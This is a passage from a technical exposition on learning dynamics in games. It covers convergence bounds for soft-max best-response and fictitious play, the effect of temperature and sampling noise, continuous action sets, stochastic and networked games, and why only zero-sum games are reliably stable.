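where N is the larger number of actions. For two actions at τ = 0.1, that is two in a billion. The resulting bound on the number of rounds is exponential in 1/ε. For a gap of 0.1 in a two-by-two game, it exceeds 10¹⁷⁰ even before its constant factor.

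Poor actions matter because they may improve when the opponent's strategy changes. In Moon's three-column game at τ = 0.02, the column player at the soft-max equilibrium plays column 1 about once in 270,000 rounds. If the row player's probability of row 1 dropped below 1/4, column 1 would become better for the column player than column 3, but the column player could take a very long time to discover this because it plays column 1 so rarely.

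Chen and colleagues therefore add exploration. The strategy now moves towards a mixture that puts weight 1 − τ on the soft-max reply and weight τ on the uniform strategy, so no action's probability falls below τ/N. With constant steps, the expected true gap after T rounds is at most

20√N · T(1 − β)^T + 2Nα/τ + 32N^(3/2)√α/τ^(3/2) + 40N³β/(ατ²) + 18Nτ.

The last term requires τ to be of order ε. The term with √α then requires α to be of order ε⁵, and the term with β/α, which comes from the lag in the estimates, requires β to be of order ε⁸. The effect of the starting point decays at rate β, so the number of rounds is about ε^(−8), up to logarithms.

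Faizal and colleagues reach almost the same exponent without adding exploration, because their starting strategies supply it. They use the division and start both players at even mixtures. After T rounds, each strategy still contains a share (1 − β)^T of the even start, so every action has a probability of at least (1 − β)^T/N. The run can stop once the influence of the start, and with it this share, has fallen to about ε.

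In their proof, the error shrinks slightly more slowly than the leftover share, so the smallest probability is of order ε^(1+ν) for some small ν > 0. The step size β must be of order ε times this probability times (β/α)². Since β/α is of order τ³, and so ε³, the number of rounds is about ε^(−(8+ν)). The guarantee is for the strategies at the planned final round. If the players continue with the same constant step, the leftover share keeps shrinking and the argument no longer applies.

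Chen and colleagues also list results for online mirror descent, which moves the current strategy in the direction of the estimated payoffs instead of towards a soft-max reply.

| Method | Source of exploration | Bound on rounds for a true gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-max replies, Chen and colleagues | Soft-max reply only | Exponential in 1/ε |
| Soft-max replies, Chen and colleagues | Added uniform mixing | ε^(−8) |
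| Soft-max replies, Faizal and colleagues | Even start | ε^(−(8+ν)) |
| Mirror descent, earlier result | Depends on the method | ε^(−8) |
| Mirror descent, later results | Depends on the method | ε^(−5) and ε^(−4) |

The exponents are not a reliable way to rank the methods. The soft-max bounds are for the expected gap, whereas the earlier mirror-descent result holds with high probability. In Faizal and colleagues' bound, a smaller ν improves the exponent but increases the constant. Their bound also grows as N¹⁰, where N is the number of actions, and the five terms above imply growth of about N¹¹ for Chen and colleagues' bound.

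All these figures are upper bounds, and the number of rounds actually needed can be far lower. In a two-by-two game, Chen and colleagues' guarantee with exploration requires about 5 × 10²⁹ rounds if a target of 0.1 is split equally among the five terms.

A rough linear calculation for the example gives a very different figure. The noise in the estimated payoffs must be small compared with τ, which requires α of order τ². The lag condition then requires β of order τ⁴. With τ proportional to ε, the number of rounds grows roughly as ε^(−4). At τ = 0.1, steps of α = 0.002 and β = 0.000001 meet both conditions without the division, and cutting a small error tenfold takes about 3 million rounds, compared with 820 for players who see each other's mixed strategies. The calculation applies near a saddle point where both players use all their actions often. Rarely used actions would slow learning.

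### A simulation at several temperatures

Chen and colleagues' three-by-three simulation uses the original rule, without the division or added exploration. The average gap over 100 runs settled higher at higher temperatures. The step sizes are α = 0.5 and β = 0.01. The row player's payoffs are as follows, where c is a positive number that the user can choose.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
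|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | c | 1 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When c is above 3, the saddle point is exactly (1/3, 2/3, 0) for the row player and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for the column player, because column 1 then gives the column player an expected loss greater than the game's value of 1/3. Chen and colleagues describe the saddle point as approaching this pair as c grows.

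Three choices affect how well the remaining gaps in the simulation measure smoothing bias at the stated τ. First, each player divides its list of estimates by the list's Euclidean length before applying soft-max, which multiplies the temperature by that length. At the saddle point with c = 10, the effective temperatures are 0.82τ for the row player and 2.71τ for the column player, so the smoothing bias at low temperatures is about 0.81τ, compared with 0.46τ for ordinary soft-max replies.

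The large α also makes the estimates very noisy, since each new payoff gets half the weight. At the saddle point, rows 1 and 2 earn the same on average, but the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Averaged over this noise, even an exact best reply changes with the opponent's strategy about as gradually as a soft-max reply at a temperature of 0.4. A rough calculation that leaves out row 3 and column 1 gives a remaining gap of about 0.14 from this effect alone, even with τ close to zero.

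The simulation's ratio β/α is 0.02, far above the limit set by the convergence theorem without exploration. For three actions, that limit is 0.000008 at τ = 1, the highest temperature the theorem covers, and lower at lower temperatures. The simulation therefore illustrates the effect of temperature but does not test the theorem's rate.

### Telling smoothing bias from sampling noise

Someone who simulates such players usually knows A and can compute V from the true payoffs at the current pair of strategies. As with full information, the remaining gap is smoothing bias if V is close to zero. If V stays well above zero, the cause is noise, lagging estimates, steps that are too large or too short a run.

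Changing the run one element at a time helps to separate the causes.

| Change | Effect on smoothing bias | Effect on sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average the strategies over many late rounds, then compute the gap | Almost none | Falls |
| Halve α and β and double the number of rounds | Almost none | Falls |
| Halve τ with the same step sizes | Roughly halves in most games | Usually grows |

The mean of the gaps from 100 runs still includes the scatter of each run, because the gap is convex. Averaging the 100 pairs of strategies first and then computing one gap removes most of this scatter.

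Noisy estimates add extra smoothing to the soft-max reply, which shifts the centre around which the strategies scatter. Averaging the strategies therefore does not remove this effect, but reducing α does, provided β also falls so that the estimates still keep up with the strategies. If the gap of the averaged strategies falls when both steps shrink at the same τ, noise caused part of the original gap.

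A player who sees only their own payoffs cannot compute the gap or V, but can partly check whether their strategy has settled at its soft-max reply. Near the soft-max equilibrium, the player's own possible gain is τ(H(x) − H_∞(x)), which requires only x and τ. The player can also estimate this gain directly by holding x fixed for a long test period, averaging the payoffs of each action separately, and subtracting the overall average payoff from the highest of these averages. If the estimate is clearly larger than the formula's value, and the excess remains in a longer test, the strategy has not settled. The test works only if the opponent's strategy also stays roughly constant, and collecting a hundred payoffs for an action played with probability 0.001 takes about 100,000 rounds.

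## Continuous action sets, stochastic games and the limits of the zero-sum case

### Continuous action sets

A player who chooses a bid or a price from an interval has infinitely many actions. A mixed strategy is then usually a probability density x(a), and the soft-max reply has a density proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), where u(a) is the average payoff of action a.

The bound τ log n on one player's loss is useless for continuous action sets, because log n grows without limit as a grid of n evenly spaced actions approximates an interval more finely. Entropy also has no lower bound. The entropy of a density x is −∫ x log x, so a uniform distribution on an interval of width δ has entropy log δ, which tends to minus infinity as δ shrinks to zero. Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, therefore assign an entropy of minus infinity to any strategy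 without a density, including every single action.

The remedy is to replace τH(x) with −τKL(x‖r), as in the method with a moving reference, except that the reference strategy r stays fixed. On a grid with r uniform, H(x) = log n − KL(x‖r), so the replacement only drops a constant and leaves the soft-max best responses unchanged. The divergence is still defined when the grid is replaced by an interval.

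A bound on the loss now has to use the shape of the payoffs. Suppose the actions run from 0 to 1, r is uniform, and u never changes faster than K per unit of a. An even mix over an interval of width δ containing the best action gives up at most Kδ/2 in payoff and has a divergence of log(1/δ) from r. The soft-max reply does at least as well once the divergence is counted, so its loss is at most Kδ/2 + τ log(1/δ). Choosing δ = 2τ/K gives

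loss ≤ τ(1 + log(K/(2τ))), for τ ≤ K/2.

With K = 1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.049. If u falls linearly from a best action at 0, the actual loss is only about τ, or 0.01. The exact formula for the loss also still holds, in the form τ[log(max x/r) − KL(x‖r)], where both terms can be large while their difference stays small.

The choice of r matters more than before. No uniform distribution exists on the whole real line, so if actions are unbounded, r must be something else, such as a normal distribution. The player needs a lower temperature to reach the region around the best action if r gives that region little probability, and can't reach it at any temperature if r gives it none.

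### Convergence with continuous actions

Perkins and Leslie prove that smooth best-response dynamics converge in two-player zero-sum games where each action set is a closed, bounded interval and the payoff is bounded and changes at a limited rate. From any starting pair of strategies, the total variation distance to the soft-max equilibrium (up to a constant, the largest difference in the probability assigned to any set of actions) goes to zero.

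The Lyapunov function V cannot be used directly from every starting point. If a player starts with all probability on a single action, V is infinite, and it stays infinite because the mixture at time t still puts weight e^(−t) on that action. Perkins and Leslie therefore apply the Lyapunov argument to strategies whose densities are smooth and lie between two positive bounds, then show that every trajectory comes close to one made of such strategies.

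They also prove that smooth fictitious play converges with probability one, but in a weaker sense. The average of every smooth function of the action converges, and therefore so does the share of past actions in any interval. The total variation distance never falls, because a player's past actions are always a finite list of points, and a density gives any finite list zero probability.

Their example is a continuous version of matching pennies, in which both players choose actions between 0 and 1 and the first player receives (a − ½)(b − ½). Any two strategies with mean ½ form a saddle point. In the soft-max equilibrium, both players play uniformly at every temperature, so the smoothing bias is zero. The soft-max reply is easy to sample because it depends only on the opponent's average past action and its density is a simple exponential. With quadratic payoffs, a player could sample from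 a truncated normal distribution, but more complicated payoffs need more computationally demanding methods.

Lascu and colleagues prove the e^(−αt) rate under different assumptions. The action sets can be any region of d-dimensional space, bounded or not. The payoff must be convex in the minimising player's distribution and concave in the other player's. The payoff of each action, and its sensitivity to changes in either distribution, must be bounded. The starting strategies must have densities and a finite divergence from their soft-max replies.

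The convexity condition applies to the players' distributions over actions, not to the actions themselves. If f(a, b) is the payoff when the players choose actions a and b, the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, no matter how many peaks f has. Any bounded f therefore satisfies the condition, although sampling from the soft-max reply may be computationally hard when f has many separate peaks.

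The condition fails when a player's distribution is over something that affects the choice of action nonlinearly, such as the parameters of a neural network whose outputs pass through a soft-max. Lascu and Majka (2025), in *Non-Convex Entropic Mean-Field Optimization via Best Response Flow*, show that the process still converges exponentially to a single equilibrium if the temperature is high enough. The replies then change by less than the strategies do, as in the example game when τ exceeds 1.5. However, such a high temperature introduces a large bias. In their single-player version, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and the other constants set to 1, the sufficient condition requires a temperature of about 4.2, twice the payoff range. Their result therefore guarantees convergence only at temperatures where the soft-max equilibrium is a poor guide to the original game.

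### Games that move between states

In a stochastic game, the players' actions also affect which game they play next. In state s they play a matrix game A_s, and their actions i and j determine the probability P(s′|s, i, j) that the next state is s′. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor γ < 1.

If the players knew the value v(s′) of every state, each state would be a matrix game with entries

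Q_s(i, j) = A_s(i, j) + γ Σ P(s′|s, i, j) v(s′).

Value iteration starts with a guess for v and improves it. With the soft-max routine inside, each pass has three steps:

1. build Q_s for every state from the current v;
2. run the smooth best-response dynamics on each Q_s until V is small;
3. replace v(s) by the average payoff x_sᵀQ_s y_s.

If step 2 solved each matrix game exactly, every pass would multiply the largest error in v by at most γ. The soft-max equilibrium adds an error of up to τ log N per pass, where N is the larger of the two players' action counts, so the error in v settles at no more than τ log N/(1 − γ).

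The usual bound on the gap is larger still. A strategy computed from values with an error of e can lose on the order of e in every round, or e/(1 − γ) in total. Substituting the error in v for e gives a bias of order τ log N/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

This reasoning is too pessimistic once v has settled. v(s) then equals what the current strategies earn from state s, and a player who deviates gains at most τ log N per round, or τ log N/(1 − γ) in total. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. If the players repeat the example game forever with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the gap is 0.46, ten times the gap of a single round. The total payoffs are also ten times as large, so the gap is the same share of their range. The squared factor allows for a process that stops while its values are still wrong.

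Larger totals also require smaller steps. The range of Q_s can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the range of the payments, and the safe step shrinks roughly with the square of the range of Q_s. For payments between −1 and 3 at τ = 0.1, the step that is safe in every matrix game drops from 0.005 to 0.00005 when γ rises from 0 to 0.9.

### When the players keep separate values

Players who learn from their own payoffs each keep a separate estimate of a state's value. Let v₁ be the row player's estimate and v₂ the column player's, each measured in that player's own payoff. These estimates need not sum to zero, even though the true values do in a zero-sum game.

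Two rounds of the example game show this. Both players start with even mixtures and estimates of zero. After each round, they move the estimate for the action they played a tenth of the way to the payoff they received. They play row 1 against column 2, then row 2 against column 2, so the row player receives −1 and then 1. The row player has used each row once, so the row estimates are −0.1 and 0.1. The column player has used column 2 twice, so the second payoff has partly overwritten the first, and the column estimates are 0 and −0.01. Under even mixtures, the estimated value of the game is therefore 0 for the row player and −0.005 for the column player.

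Two such players are in effect facing a game that is not quite zero-sum. Their matrices no longer cancel, and neither do the cross terms in the two-player convergence proof. With v₁ and v₂ held fixed, the inequality for V becomes

V̇ ≤ −V + 4γ max_s |v₁(s) + v₂(s)|.

The guarantee stops improving once V is about as large as the mismatch. A proof for such learners must therefore show separately that v₁ + v₂ goes to zero. Updating the values more slowly than the strategies helps, because each state then behaves for a while like a fixed matrix game.

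The mismatch does not arise in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, because its players know all the payoffs and transition probabilities and see one another's strategies. Each player's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a target. The old estimates sum to zero across the players, as do the targets, and everyone uses the same weights, so the new estimates also sum to zero.

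### An experiment with networked games

The same paper studies a version of zero-sum polymatrix games, the many-player class mentioned earlier, in which the state can change. Three or more players form a network, and each plays only against neighbours for a fixed number of stages H. Chance picks one player from among those linked to everyone else, and only that player's action can affect the next state. Without a fixed last stage, even approximate equilibria with strategies that depend only on the current state are computationally hard to find in general.

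The September 2026 experiment uses ten random games with three players, five stages, two states and two actions per player. It uses the optimistic multiplicative weights method described earlier instead of smooth best-response dynamics, but the target is the same soft-max equilibrium. In the table, the gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy, and the last column is the theorem's upper bound on the smoothing bias, τH log 2.

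| τ | Iterations | Limit on the smoothing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2 million | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 2 million | 0.035 |
| 0.005 | 20 million | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 20 million | 0.0035 |

Lower temperatures led to smaller final gaps, and the number of iterations needed to reach them was roughly inversely proportional to the gap, as the theorem predicts. The bias limit contains only one factor of H, which replaces 1/(1 − γ) in games with a last stage.

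The experiment compares the method with value iteration that solves each stage separately. Both reach essentially the same gap, as one would expect at the same temperature. The speed comparison favors the new method, because one of its iterations updates the strategies for all ten combinations of stage and state, while one counted update of value iteration covers a single combination. At equal counts, the new method has done about ten times as many strategy updates.

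### The converse: only zero-sum games are always stable

Suppose the column player now has their own payoff matrix B, laid out like A, so that their average payoff is xᵀBy. The game is a rescaled zero-sum game if it can be made zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. Neither change affects which action a player prefers.

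Suppose a two-player game has an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that if the corresponding rest point is stable at arbitrarily low temperatures for every choice of regularisers, the game must be a rescaled zero-sum game.

To see why, let the row player's strategy move away from equilibrium by ξ and the column player's by η, where the components of each shift add up to zero. If the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, there is a pair of shifts for which

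ξᵀAη > 0 and ξᵀBη > 0.

Each player's shift makes the other's shift more profitable. The column player's shift η changes the row player's payoffs by Aη, and the row player's reply then moves by QAη/τ, where Q depends on the curvature of the regulariser. Because ξᵀAη is positive, there is a regulariser for which QAη = ξ, and another does the same for the column player. The replies to the shifts (ξ, η) are then (ξ, η)/τ, so the deviation grows at the rate 1/τ − 1. When τ is below 1, this rate is positive and the players move away from the equilibrium.

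In a coordination game, reversing one player's preference can change whether even mixing is stable. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Under soft-max replies at temperature τ, a small joint move towards heads grows at the rate 1/(2τ) − 1, so even mixing is unstable below τ = 0.5. If the column player instead wants to mismatch, the eigenvalues become −1 ± i/(2τ), and the players' strategies spiral towards even mixing at every temperature.

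Play can settle despite instability. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that in games where the players' interests coincide after rescaling, every trajectory approaches the set of soft-max equilibria. At low temperatures, each player generally ends up choosing a single action almost all the time. Almost every two-by-two game is either of this kind or a rescaled zero-sum game.

The theorem relies heavily on the condition that it covers every choice of regularisers. With entropy, the equilibrium strategies determine Q, and a mixed equilibrium outside the zero-sum class may well be stable. In 2000, Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg found three-by-three examples that are stable for some regularisers and not for others. The proof also needs more freedom in choosing regularisers than random payoff shocks allow. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture that the result still holds for shocks, but could not prove it.

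### Joint gains and a third player

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* gives the unstable shifts an economic meaning and extends the analysis to any number of players. At a fully mixed equilibrium, each player's actions all earn the same payoff. If both players shift, the row player's own shift therefore adds ξᵀAη to the row player's payoff, and the column player's own shift adds ξᵀBη to the column player's payoff. When both numbers are positive, the players could gain together by leaving the equilibrium, and under some regularisers they do leave it. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no such pair of shifts exists.

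The paper calls a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if the part of the linearised dynamics that links the players produces pure rotation under every choice of regularisers. If this holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no small joint change in strategies makes every player better off, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that depend only on the other players' strategies. The result does not extend to pure equilibria such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is stable even though both players would gain by cooperating.

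Uniform stability in a neighbourhood also ensures convergence from nearby starting points if the step size is at most of order τ², the same scaling as the step limit in zero-sum games. If the equilibrium itself is not uniformly stable, some regularisers make the rest point unstable at low temperatures, and smaller steps do not make it stable. The paper suggests that almost all regularisers would cause this instability, but leaves the question open.

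With three players, the absence of joint gains does not guarantee stability. In three-player matching pennies, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each receives 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. No joint shift away from even mixing helps all three, because if player 1 moves with player 2 and player 2 moves with player 3, then player 3 has also moved with player 1 and loses. Yet under soft-max replies, small deviations grow at the rate 1/(4τ) − 1, so even mixing is unstable below τ = 0.25. It is also the only rest point, so play cannot settle anywhere else. Hofbauer and Hopkins credit Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch with showing in 1999 that the dynamics cycle in this kind of game.

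The cycling persists even if the payoffs are made to add up to zero. Suppose player 3 pays player 1's winnings, player 1 pays player 2's and player 2 pays player 3's. No player can influence the payment they owe, so their replies don't change and the cycles remain. The networked games above avoid this because they exclude such payments. In those games, each part of a player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and one neighbour's, whereas player 3's payment here depends on the actions of players 1 and 2. With this restriction, the cross terms cancel across all the players, as they do in the two-player case.
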